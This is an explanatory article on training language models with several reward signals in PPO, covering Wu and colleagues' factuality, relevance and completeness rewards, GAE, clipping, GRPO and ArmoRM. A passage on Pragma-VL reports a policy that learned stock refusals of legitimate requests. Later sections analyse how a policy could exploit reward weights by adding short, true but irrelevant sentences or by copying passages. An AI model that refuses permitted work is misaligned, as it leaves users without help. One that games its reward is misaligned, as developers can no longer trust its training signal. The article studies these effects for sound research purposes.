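# Training language models on several rewards at once: factuality, relevance and completeness in PPO

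## Why score an answer on several qualities, and how does PPO learn from a score?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of improving a language model that can already write. The model generates answers, a second network scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually each answer gets a single score, but a variant of RLHF gives it several, each for a different quality. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, applied this variant to questions that need a paragraph-long answer. They used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train a model on three scores, for factuality, relevance and completeness.

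One of their example questions asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. The correct answer has two names, because Robert Borden retired that year and Arthur Meighen took over in July. Here are three ways to get it wrong:

- Borden held the office from 1911 to 1920, and Meighen from 1920 to 1926. (Meighen in fact left office in December 1921 and came back for a few months in 1926.)
- Both men, with the correct dates, and then a sentence on the years in which Meighen led the Conservative Party.
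- Robert Borden.

The first two answers are shortened versions of answers from models that Wu and colleagues trained; the third is an invented example. Suppose a rater gives each one 4 out of 10. The training algorithm then receives the same score three times, although the first answer has a wrong date, the second includes text that should be cut and the third leaves out a name. The score also doesn't show where in the text the fault is.

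A model can learn from a single score. Over thousands of samples, answers with wrong dates will average lower than answers with right ones, and training can pick up the difference. But learning this way is slow, and raters find it hard to give an overall judgment. Wu and colleagues had the same workers state which of two answers they preferred overall, and a network trained on 14,981 such pairs agreed with the human choice 57.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A network that compared answers on completeness alone reached 70.9% with 6,821 pairs. The gap may overstate the advantage of the narrower question, since the completeness labels came from a mechanical comparison with corrected answers and could simply be easier to predict. The trained model's answers are better evidence of a single score's limits. Training on the overall preference score raised that score and greatly reduced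 factual errors, but the model made more errors of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence than before.

### Three qualities

Wu and colleagues define factuality as agreement with the reference passages that accompany the question. A statement is an error if the passages contradict it, or if they cannot confirm it, even if it is true. Relevance means that each part of the answer helps answer the question, and repetition and incoherence also count against it. Completeness means that the answer includes every reply to the question that the passages contain, plus the background a reader needs to understand it.

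Relevance and completeness resemble two older measures from information retrieval, precision and recall. Let $W$ be the pieces of information that the question calls for and $A$ the pieces that the answer contains. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap W|}{|A|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap W|}{|W|}.$$

The Canadian question requires two pieces of information, one for each man. The answer that mentions the party leadership contains three, so its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1. The answer "Robert Borden" has precision 1 and recall 1/2. Adding a sentence can never lower recall but can easily lower precision, so recall tends to be higher for longer answers and precision for shorter ones. The answer with the wrong date has precision and recall of 1 if we consider only what it is about, so factuality needs its own score.

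The word "precision" has a second use in this field. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a paper on training models to reason before they answer, uses "factual precision" to mean roughly the share of an answer's claims that are true. It computes this as $F/(T+1)$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. In Wu and colleagues' terms, this quantity falls under factuality. The 2025 paper also uses "relevance" differently, to mean a language model's judgment of whether the new answer is better than the one the untrained model would have given.

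### The models in the loop

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At step $t$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token $a_t$ based on the state $s_t$, which consists of the prompt and the tokens so far. The mapping from states to these probabilities is called the policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers take prompts paired with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each token of those answers more probable. Wu and colleagues did this with 1,000 examples on T5-large, a small model by present standards. Developers then keep two copies of the network. Reinforcement learning changes one copy, called the policy. The other, the reference model, stays frozen so that developers can measure how far the policy has moved from it.

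A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. It learns from human judgements before PPO begins and does not change during PPO. The value model, $V(s_t)$, takes an unfinished answer and predicts the reward still to come. It learns alongside the policy. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, note how much memory it takes to hold all four networks at once. Wu and colleagues used a smaller T5 for the value model because a larger one would not fit on their hardware.

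### One PPO step

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. With a language model, a training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts, generate an answer to each with the current policy, and store the probability of every token.
2. Run the reward model. This places a reward $r_t$ on certain tokens; a single overall score lands on the last token only. Subtract a small charge at each token for departing from the reference model.
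3. Run the value model on every partial answer and compute an advantage for every token.
4. Update the policy, usually in several passes over the same batch, so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less. Fit the value model to the rewards that arrived.
5. Throw the batch away and sample again.

The advantage measures how much better a token turned out than one would have expected from that state. Formally it is the expected reward after choosing $a_t$, minus the expected reward from $s_t$ before the choice. Nobody knows either quantity exactly, so PPO estimates the difference, normally with the formula of Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

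$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Here $T$ is the position of the last token, and the value after it is zero. The term $\delta_t$ measures the surprise at one token, which is the reward there plus the value model's new prediction, minus its old one. Suppose the policy writes "1926" where the passages support "1921", and the value model's prediction falls from 0.4 to −0.1. With $\gamma=1$ and no reward at that token, $\delta_t=-0.5$, so the wrong date counts against the policy before any reward arrives.

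The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards; work on language models usually sets it at or near 1. The parameter $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the value model. At $\lambda=0$ the advantage is $\delta_t$, which varies little but is wrong wherever the value model is wrong. At $\lambda=1$ (and $\gamma=1$), the value model's predictions for later states cancel, leaving the sum of the rewards that followed minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is right on average but very noisy, because it depends on the random sampling of every later token.

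The choice of $\lambda$ matters for rewards that arrive late, such as a completeness score, which can only be given once the answer is finished. Wu and colleagues settled on 0.95 for training with three rewards and 0.99 for training with one. In a 100-token answer with $\gamma=1$, a reward on the last token contributes directly to the first token's advantage with a weight of $0.95^{99}$, about 0.006, compared with about 0.37 for $\lambda=0.99$. At 0.95, a final reward therefore affects the first tokens almost entirely through the value model's predictions.

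Step 4 has a danger in it. The batch came from the policy as it stood at sampling time, and after a few passes the policy is no longer that one. Clipping limits the damage. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{old}}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ is the average over the tokens in the batch, $p_t$ is the probability that the policy now gives to token $a_t$, $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is the probability it gave at sampling time, $\rho_t$ is the factor by which the one has changed into the other, and "clip" holds that factor between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good token that had probability 0.10 brings no further gain once it passes 0.12, and a bad one brings none once it drops below 0.08. The minimum covers the remaining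 case. If a bad token has somehow risen to 0.15, the unclipped term is the lower of the two, so it counts in full and pulls the probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues compared training with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint on updates, though the second average was negative because of a single task. The policies were tiny networks that moved jointed bodies, so the results are weak evidence of how much clipping matters for a language model.

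### Distance from the reference model

Clipping compares the policy with itself a moment ago. Many small, permitted steps can still carry it a long way from where it started, and the charge in step 2 is there for that. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

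The KL divergence compares how probable the policy and the reference model make each answer $y$ to prompt $x$. It is the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would hardly ever produce. PPO applies it token by token, subtracting $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big)$ from the reward, where the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference model lowers the reward by $0.69\beta$. A token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference model raises the reward, but the average penalty over the policy's own answers is never negative.

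### From PPO to GRPO

PPO was the usual choice when this line of work began. In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert traces this to ChatGPT, whose developers were known to use a variant of PPO. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), which trained T5 models of three sizes for factuality, relevance and completeness, still cited common practice as its reason for using PPO.

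The main alternative to PPO is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to remove the need for a value model. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original work), scores them all, and sets the advantage of answer $i$ to $\hat A_i=(R_i-\text{mean})/\text{std}$, where $R_i$ is its score and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Every token in the answer gets that same advantage, so basic GRPO does not identify which sentence lowered the score. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but moves the KL term from the reward into the objective. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, which did better on its two mathematics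 benchmarks.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, call GRPO a turning point for training models to reason, and much work from 2025 and 2026 uses it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports using GRPO for factuality training, with and without a relevance term in the reward.

### What "several reward heads" can mean

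A reward head scores one quality of an answer. Wu and colleagues trained three heads as separate networks. The alternative is one shared network with a small output for each quality. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), each quality's score is a linear function of the same internal representation of the question and answer. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which is about generating research questions, keeps a 20-billion-parameter language model frozen, trains a light head for each objective on top of it, and adds up their scores. Sharing a network saves memory, but anything the network fails to represent is missing from every score.

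The heads of a "multi-head" reward model can also all estimate the same overall reward, rather than separate qualities. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses such a model and trains on the lowest of the heads' estimates to guard against any one head's mistakes.

*Pragma-VL* (2026) provides some evidence that separate outputs are worth having. Working with models that take images as well as text, it compared a reward model with a single output to alternatives with distinct heads for helpfulness and harmlessness. The policy trained with GRPO against the single-output reward model came to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. These refusals were unhelpful and lacked robust safety warnings, so the policy fell short on both qualities. The comparison covers only one base model and one pair of qualities.

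## How are factuality, relevance and completeness each turned into a score?

Wu and colleagues trained their three reward models on QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset they built for the purpose. Its questions come from ASQA, an earlier collection of factual questions that are ambiguous enough to need an answer in several parts. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages containing the material for a reply, so the policy has to select information but does not need to remember it. The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The human-written answers average about 65 words.

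Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 of the training questions. The fine-tuned model then generated one answer to each of the other 2,853 and to each development question, and crowd workers marked the mistakes in these answers. Wu and colleagues chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification test. Marking an answer took about six minutes, while ASQA's annotators had needed about 15 minutes to write one.

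### What the annotators marked

Workers highlighted each faulty stretch of text and gave it one of five labels: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, or incoherent. Wu and colleagues then grouped inconsistent and unverifiable statements, which a worker can only detect by checking the passages, as factual errors. They grouped the rest as relevance errors, including incoherence, which made up only 1% of the errors. Workers also listed any passage sentences with information that the answer should have included, and rewrote the answer to fix everything they had marked.

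A direct answer to the question always counted as relevant. Under the instructions, background counted only if it also appeared in a human-written reference answer, which the workers could see. Whether background counts as useful or as padding therefore depends on what one ASQA annotator included.

Relevance errors made up 76% of the marked spans and factual errors 24%. Three in four answers were missing information they should have included. Of the passage sentences that workers listed as missing, 31% answered the question and the rest gave background.

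Two workers independently marked the same 300 answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence had a relevance error 83% of the time, on whether a sentence had a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore gave one relevance reward per sub-sentence, one factuality reward per sentence and one completeness reward per answer.

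These percentages include agreement by chance. Two workers who each randomly labeled three-quarters of answers incomplete would agree 62.5% of the time. Relevance errors occur in about 48% of sub-sentences, so chance agreement on relevance is about 50%. The 83% agreement on relevance is therefore slightly stronger than the 85% on completeness.

### Irrelevant text escapes the factual check

Each span could have only one label, and irrelevance took priority over factual error. If the model had got the dates wrong in the sentence about Arthur Meighen's years as party leader, the worker would still have marked it only as irrelevant.

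The 24% share for factual errors is therefore an undercount. The labels also cause a problem for training a factuality model, because an irrelevant sentence with a false date isn't marked as a factual error and would be treated as true. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues excluded from the factuality model's training loss every sentence marked with a relevance error but no factual error. That left 1,600 sentences with a factual error and 3,411 with no error.

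During PPO the factuality model scores every sentence, including irrelevant ones, but its training included almost no labelled examples of irrelevant sentences, so nobody can tell from the annotations how often it scores them correctly. The human evaluation of the finished policies has the same gap, because Wu and colleagues excluded sub-sentences with only a relevance error when they calculated the rate of factual errors. A policy that padded its answers with false but irrelevant statements would therefore score badly on relevance without any change in its measured rate of factual errors.

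### Three reward models

All three reward models start from Longformer-base, a network that turns long texts into numerical representations and does not generate text. They differ in input, reward density (how often they give a score), training loss and output.

The relevance reward model takes the question and the answer as input, without the passages, on the assumption that irrelevant remarks can be recognised without them. The software splits the answer into sentences, splits those at commas and semicolons, and places a separator marker before each resulting sub-sentence. At each marker, a small classification layer on top of Longformer labels the sub-sentence that follows "has error" or "no error". In training, a sub-sentence counts as faulty if any marked relevance error overlaps it. Wu and colleagues first discarded marked spans of fewer than five words, which mostly carried little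 information or came from overly strict workers. This left 7,379 sub-sentences with errors and 8,059 without.

In PPO, a piece of text gets a reward of +1 if the classifier labels it "no error" and −1 if it labels it "has error". One trained policy, asked where the flat iron cut of beef comes from, wrote a sentence that names the muscle and then, after a comma, adds that butcher shops sometimes display the cut. Annotators marked only the second half as an error. Correct scores would be +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, whereas a single score for the whole sentence would either reward the padding or penalize naming the muscle. The classifier's confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a piece that barely passes gets the same +1 as an obviously good one.

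**Factuality.** The input is the question, the passages and the answer, with a marker before each whole sentence. Training is the same as for relevance, except in which sentences are left out of the loss. The reward is again +1 or −1.

**Completeness.** This model scores the question, passages and answer as a whole and returns a single number that can take any value. It learned from pairs of answers to the same question, of which one was more complete. Workers never compared answers on completeness, so Wu and colleagues derived the pairs from the corrected answers:

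1. Match each sub-sentence of the corrected answer to the passage sentence whose wording overlaps with it most. Call the resulting set of passage sentences $S$.
2. Sample four new answers from the fine-tuned model and match their sub-sentences in the same way, which gives a set $S'$ for each.
3. Give each answer the score $|S'\cap S|/|S|$.
4. Pair up the four answers, label the higher-scoring one in each pair as better, and drop ties.

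Wu and colleagues checked 50 of the matches by hand and found over 90% correct.

The score in step 3 is recall, measured as the share of required passage sentences that the answer covers. An answer that covers three of four required sentences gets 0.75, even if it also copies ten unneeded sentences. False details can also go unpenalized. "Meighen was prime minister from 1920 to 1926" overlaps heavily with the passage sentence that gives his real dates, so it would probably count as covering that sentence.

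The model learned from each pair by minimising

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^{+})-R(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the question with its passages, $y^{+}$ the more complete answer and $y^{-}$ the less complete one. If the model gives them 0.4 and −0.1, then $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$ and the loss is 0.47. With the two scores swapped the loss would be 0.97. Only the difference counts, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. Zero therefore has no particular meaning on the completeness scale, whereas on the other two scales it is the midpoint between a good segment and a bad one.

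| Reward model | Input | Density | Learned from | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | question, answer | sub-sentence | 15,438 labelled sub-sentences | +1 or −1 | 69.6% of sub-sentences |
| Factuality | question, passages, answer | sentence | 5,011 labelled sentences | +1 or −1 | 77.8% of sentences |
| Completeness | question, passages, answer | whole answer | 6,821 pairs | any number | 70.9% of pairs |
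| Overall preference, for comparison | question, passages, answer | whole answer | 14,981 pairs | any number | 57.2% of pairs |

### Where the models go wrong

Wu and colleagues inspected 20 sub-sentences on which the relevance model disagreed with the human label, and all 20 contained background. The model sometimes rejected background that the workers had accepted and sometimes accepted closely related information that they had marked as irrelevant, but it rarely rejected a direct answer. Training probably can't remove all of this error, because the workers judged background by the reference answer, which the model's input does not include. The same remark can therefore be relevant under one question and irrelevant under a very similar one, for reasons the model can't learn from its input.

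In another sample of 20, the factuality model's mistakes often involved sentences that heavily rephrased the passages instead of copying them. If that pattern holds during training, copying is a safer way for a policy to earn factuality reward. The model did better on the errors that matter most, which were in direct answers where the policy's output contained made-up information or the wrong name from a passage. These made up over 80% of the factual errors marked by workers, and the model detected over 80% of them. For completeness, Wu and colleagues reported accuracy but no inspection of individual mistakes.

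### What the accuracy figures mean

The factuality model looks like the best of the three, but it also had the highest baseline. About 68% of the labelled sentences in its training data have no factual error, so a rule that always answered "no error" would be about 68% accurate. The same rule would be about 52% accurate on relevance. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* provides a rough check on these baselines, because it trained the same kinds of Longformer scorer for as little as a couple of steps and as long as several thousand. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, from 49% to 69% for relevance and from 44% to 70% for completeness. The least accurate scorers had presumably learned almost nothing.

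Each classifier's error rate in each direction is more informative than its accuracy. Wu and colleagues also report F1 scores, which average the share of flagged segments that are really faulty and the share of faulty segments that the model flags. The F1 score is 68.5% for relevance and 67.5% for factuality. If faulty segments are as common in the development data as in the training data, these scores and the accuracies imply that the relevance model flags about 69% of faulty sub-sentences and wrongly flags about 30% of sound ones. The factuality model flags about 72% of faulty sentences and wrongly flags about 20% of sound ones. For both models, roughly a third of the −1 scores would go to text that the workers had accepted.

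The classifier figures can't be compared directly with the 70.9% for completeness. A classifier labels one segment at a time, and the score it could get by guessing depends on how common errors are. A pairwise model picks the better of two answers to the same question, so guessing always gives 50%, and dropping ties removes the closest cases. There is also no fixed conversion between the two kinds of figure, because pairwise accuracy depends on how far apart the answers are in quality. Suppose a classifier labels 70% of sub-sentences correctly, with independent mistakes, and ranks two ten-part answers by how many parts it accepts. If eight parts of one answer are sound and five of the other, it picks the better answer about 72% of the time. If the numbers are nine and three, the same classifier does so about 88% of the time.

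Only the figures for completeness and overall preference share a format, though their labels came from different sources.

A more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, the policies that did best on each quality were trained with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. The evidence is thin, because the policies were scored by three other reward models with accuracies of only 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, and no person checked the answers. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't show how well a reward model will score the policy's answers once training has changed them. Wu and colleagues chose not to use their reward models on ChatGPT's answers because models trained on T5's output might not generalise to them.

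### One network per quality or one network for all

Using separate networks let Wu and colleagues give each quality its own input, density and loss. Because Longformer-base is small, training with three reward models took only about 1% longer than training with one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, describe a separate reward model for each quality as the usual approach, and they reused QA-FEEDBACK as four datasets, for relevance, factuality, completeness and overall preference. A developer with separate networks can also add a quality, such as conciseness or appropriate refusal, without retraining the existing networks. Coman (2025) lists both alongside faithfulness, relevance and completeness for answers based on retrieved documents.

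Sharing one network among the rewards saves more memory when the scorers are larger. Three separate 8-billion-parameter networks need memory for 24 billion parameters, and a shared network needs a third of that. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a shared network of this size. It starts from a version of Llama-3 8B already trained to give a single reward score. The network converts a prompt and answer into a vector of features, and one linear layer converts the features into 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness, truthfulness, verbosity and safety. None of the 19 corresponds exactly to relevance or completeness.

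ArmoRM's heads learned from ratings rather than pairs. Pairs record only which answer is better, so they would treat answers rated 1 and 5 the same as answers rated 2 and 3. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and given ratings. The ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, which Wang and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 1. No dataset rated every quality, so the loss skips any ratings an example lacks. Wang and colleagues kept near-duplicates such as the two "helpfulness" ratings as separate outputs, because one came from human annotators and the other from GPT-4. The large network stayed frozen, and fitting the linear layer needed only an ordinary processor.

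A second component, the gating layer, merges the 19 scores into one. It is a small network that takes the features of the prompt alone and outputs 19 non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. The purpose is to let the mixture depend on the request, with a large coefficient for safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when it asks for help with mathematics. The final score is

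$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}\big),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the coefficient for quality $i$ given prompt $x$, $r_i$ is that quality's score and $r_{\text{verbose}}$ is the verbosity score. The subtraction is there because most of the 19 scores rose with length. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. They then trained the gating layer on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with everything else frozen.

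ArmoRM with its gating layer scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. The single-score model it started from scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of the gain over the single-score model came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The comparison does not separate the effect of the 19 outputs from that of the gating layer or the further training data. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy against ArmoRM, so the result shows only how well it ranks finished answers.

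ArmoRM rates the whole answer once for each quality, so it cannot show which sentence caused a low rating. This is due more to the choice of training data than to the shared network, since a shared network could produce judgments at markers inside the text, as Longformer does. However, all heads on a shared network must use the same input, so a relevance head would receive the passages even if they didn't help it.

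### Several heads for one quality

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* uses several heads on a shared base, much like ArmoRM, but its heads all estimate the same overall reward. A wider spread between their scores indicates a less certain estimate. The policy receives the lowest score, so an answer earns a high reward only if every head's score is high.

The policy and reward models in the experiment each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model served as the standard of true quality. By that standard, three heads on one shared base protected the policy about as well as three separate reward models, and better than a single reward model. The shared version also needed one pass over the reward data instead of three.

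Taking the minimum suits an ensemble because its heads all score the same quality, so when two of them give an answer different scores, at least one score is wrong. When heads score different qualities, their scores can differ and all be correct. For example, the answer "Robert Borden" deserves a high score for factuality and a low one for completeness.

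## How do several scores become one training signal?

PPO works with one reward per token. The three reward models produce something else: a relevance score for every sub-sentence, a factuality score for every sentence and a completeness score for the whole answer, perhaps fifteen numbers in all. Wu and colleagues multiply each score by a weight and place it on the last token of the text it refers to:

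$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb 1\big(t=T_j^k\big)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

$K$ is the number of reward models, here three. Reward model $k$ divides the answer $y$ into $L_k$ segments, and $R_k(x,y,j)$ is its score for segment $j$, whose last token is at position $T_j^k$. The indicator $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when $t$ is that position and 0 otherwise. The double sum is therefore zero for most tokens, while a token that ends both a sub-sentence and a sentence gets two scores. The completeness model treats the whole answer as one segment, so its score goes to the final token.

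The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight and searched between 0 and 0.5 for values of the other two that let all three rewards rise during training.

The last term is the KL penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0.3. It applies to every token, including those that get no score. PPO does not differentiate through the penalty, so the penalty, like the scores, affects the policy only through the advantages.

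### From sampled answer to update

The formula changes only the reward step of PPO. In Wu and colleagues' version, the policy samples answers of up to 200 tokens, drawing each token from the 20 most likely. The reward models run on the finished answers, so an early token's score can depend on later text. The algorithm uses the combined rewards to compute an advantage and a value-model target for every token. The clipped policy updates then run as usual, while the value model learns to predict its targets by minimising the squared error.

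The value model's target is meant to be the sum of the rewards still to come. As printed, Wu and colleagues' formula stops adding rewards one token before the end and uses an older copy of the value model to predict the rest. This would leave the completeness reward out of the target. It is probably an indexing error, but it could mislead anyone who reimplements the method from the formula.

The three scores merge before the advantage calculation. A single value model with one output is used, and nothing after the merge records which score a reward came from. The full run used 80,000 sampled answers, about five passes through the training questions, and took 15 hours on two A100 GPUs.

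### One answer, token by token

A model might answer the question about Canada's prime minister in 1920 with "Borden governed until 1920. Meighen followed until 1926, also leading the party." If each word with its punctuation counts as one token, the answer has 12 tokens, in two sentences and three sub-sentences.

Suppose the classifiers make no mistakes. The first sentence is true and relevant. The second has a false date, and the part after its comma is padding. Let the completeness model give the answer 0.4, an invented figure. The scores then land on three tokens:

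- "1920." ends a sub-sentence and a sentence, both good, and gets $0.3+0.5=0.8$.
- "1926," ends a relevant sub-sentence and gets 0.3. It contains the factual error, but the sentence isn't over, so no factuality score lands here.
- "party." ends an irrelevant sub-sentence, a false sentence and the answer, and gets $-0.3-0.5+0.3\times0.4=-0.68$.

If the KL penalty is 0.01 at every token and $\beta=0.3$, the policy makes each token about 3% more probable than the reference model does. The scores add up to 0.42 and the penalties to 0.12, so the total reward for the answer is 0.30. Real penalties vary from token to token, and some are negative.

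The advantages also depend on the value model's predictions, which are invented here too. The easiest way to calculate the advantages by hand is to start at the last token and work backwards with a recurrence that Shen and colleagues give, $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\hat A_{t+1}$. The table uses $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$.

| Token | Reward $r_t$ | Predicted value before the token | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat A_t$ |
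|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "Borden" | −0.01 | 1.18 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 4 "1920." | 0.79 | 1.21 | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| 5 "Meighen" | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0 | −0.83 |
| 8 "1926," | 0.29 | 0.55 | −0.70 | −0.97 |
| 9 "also" | −0.01 | −0.44 | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| 12 "party." | −0.69 | −0.71 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The six tokens left out have a reward of −0.01 and no surprise, because the value model expects the charge.

The false date has a positive reward but the lowest advantage in the answer. The value model's prediction falls by almost a point after "1926,", because a sentence with a wrong date will lose its factuality reward when it ends. The prediction therefore already accounts for the −0.69 reward at "party.", and the advantage there is close to zero. If the value model always predicted zero, then (leaving out the KL terms) "party." would have an advantage of −0.68 and "1926," only −0.25, so most of the penalty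 for the date would fall on an unrelated word.

The token "1920." ends a sentence with no errors, but its advantage is −0.69 because penalties later in the answer count against every token before them. This is sampling noise that should cancel out over many samples, since in some of them the same first sentence is followed by a better second one.

### Density changes the weights

Factuality has the largest weight, but relevance can contribute more to the total reward because each weight applies to a single score and relevance has more scores. In an answer of 4 sentences and 10 sub-sentences, relevance can contribute up to $10\times0.3=3.0$ and factuality up to $4\times0.5=2.0$. Completeness has only one score, which is multiplied by 0.3.

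The effect of the single completeness score depends on how much it varies. On the test questions, the average score rose from −0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.14 after it, which adds about 0.06 to the reward after weighting. Turning one false sentence into a true one adds 1.0, and making one irrelevant sub-sentence relevant adds 0.6. Completeness scores surely vary more between individual answers than these averages do, but a policy can still gain much more reward from the two dense components, factuality and relevance.

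The policy also controls how many scores it receives. Each additional sentence can add 0.5 for factuality, and each of its sub-sentences adds or subtracts 0.3. A true but irrelevant sentence with no comma therefore receives $0.5-0.3=0.2$ before the KL penalty. With a comma in the middle, it counts as two irrelevant sub-sentences and receives $0.5-0.6=-0.1$. These weights slightly reward adding short, true but irrelevant sentences, provided they contain no comma.

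Dividing each component by its number of segments would bring the maximum contributions back to 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality. But it would also reduce the penalty for each mistake in longer answers. Correcting one false sentence would raise the reward by 0.25 in a four-sentence answer but only 0.125 in an eight-sentence one, so a policy could make an error matter less by adding more sentences. Another remedy is to rescale each component by how much it varies, which doesn't depend on the individual answer's segment count.

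Denser rewards also arrive sooner, which gives them more weight in the advantages of early tokens. Take an answer of 100 tokens with sub-sentences of 10 tokens and sentences of 25. With $\lambda=0.95$, the first relevance reward has a weight of $0.95^{9}\approx0.63$ in the first token's advantage, the first factuality reward $0.95^{24}\approx0.29$, and the completeness reward about 0.006. A good value model makes up for the difference, as it did for the false date above, but with a poor one the training signal for early tokens comes mostly from relevance.

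### Detoxification: the same reward, paid more often

In the question-answering experiment, the overall preference reward used for comparison differs from the three rewards in content as well as density, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of density. Wu and colleagues ran a separate experiment that measured only toxicity. GPT-2 large continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence-level prompts from the web that tend to elicit offensive text from language models. The score came from Perspective, an online classifier that rates text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

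One version of the training gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The other gave a reward after every sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence minus its toxicity after it. Suppose toxicity starts at zero and Perspective rates the text 0.05, 0.45 and 0.40 after the first, second and third sentences. The rewards are then −0.05, −0.40 and +0.05, so the second sentence gets nearly all the penalty.

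The sentence rewards add up to −0.40, and the single reward would be 0.60. The intermediate ratings cancel in the sum, so the two totals differ by 1 for any continuation. Both versions therefore favour the same continuations but give the reward at different times. The relevance and factuality rewards in question answering don't cancel like this, so longer answers can receive a higher total reward there.

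| | Toxicity | Perplexity | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 | | |
| One reward per answer | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

Toxicity is the score of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged over the test prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2, and lower values indicate more fluent writing. All figures are averages over three runs. The sentence-level version ended with lower toxicity and almost no loss of fluency, and its toxicity fell faster during training.

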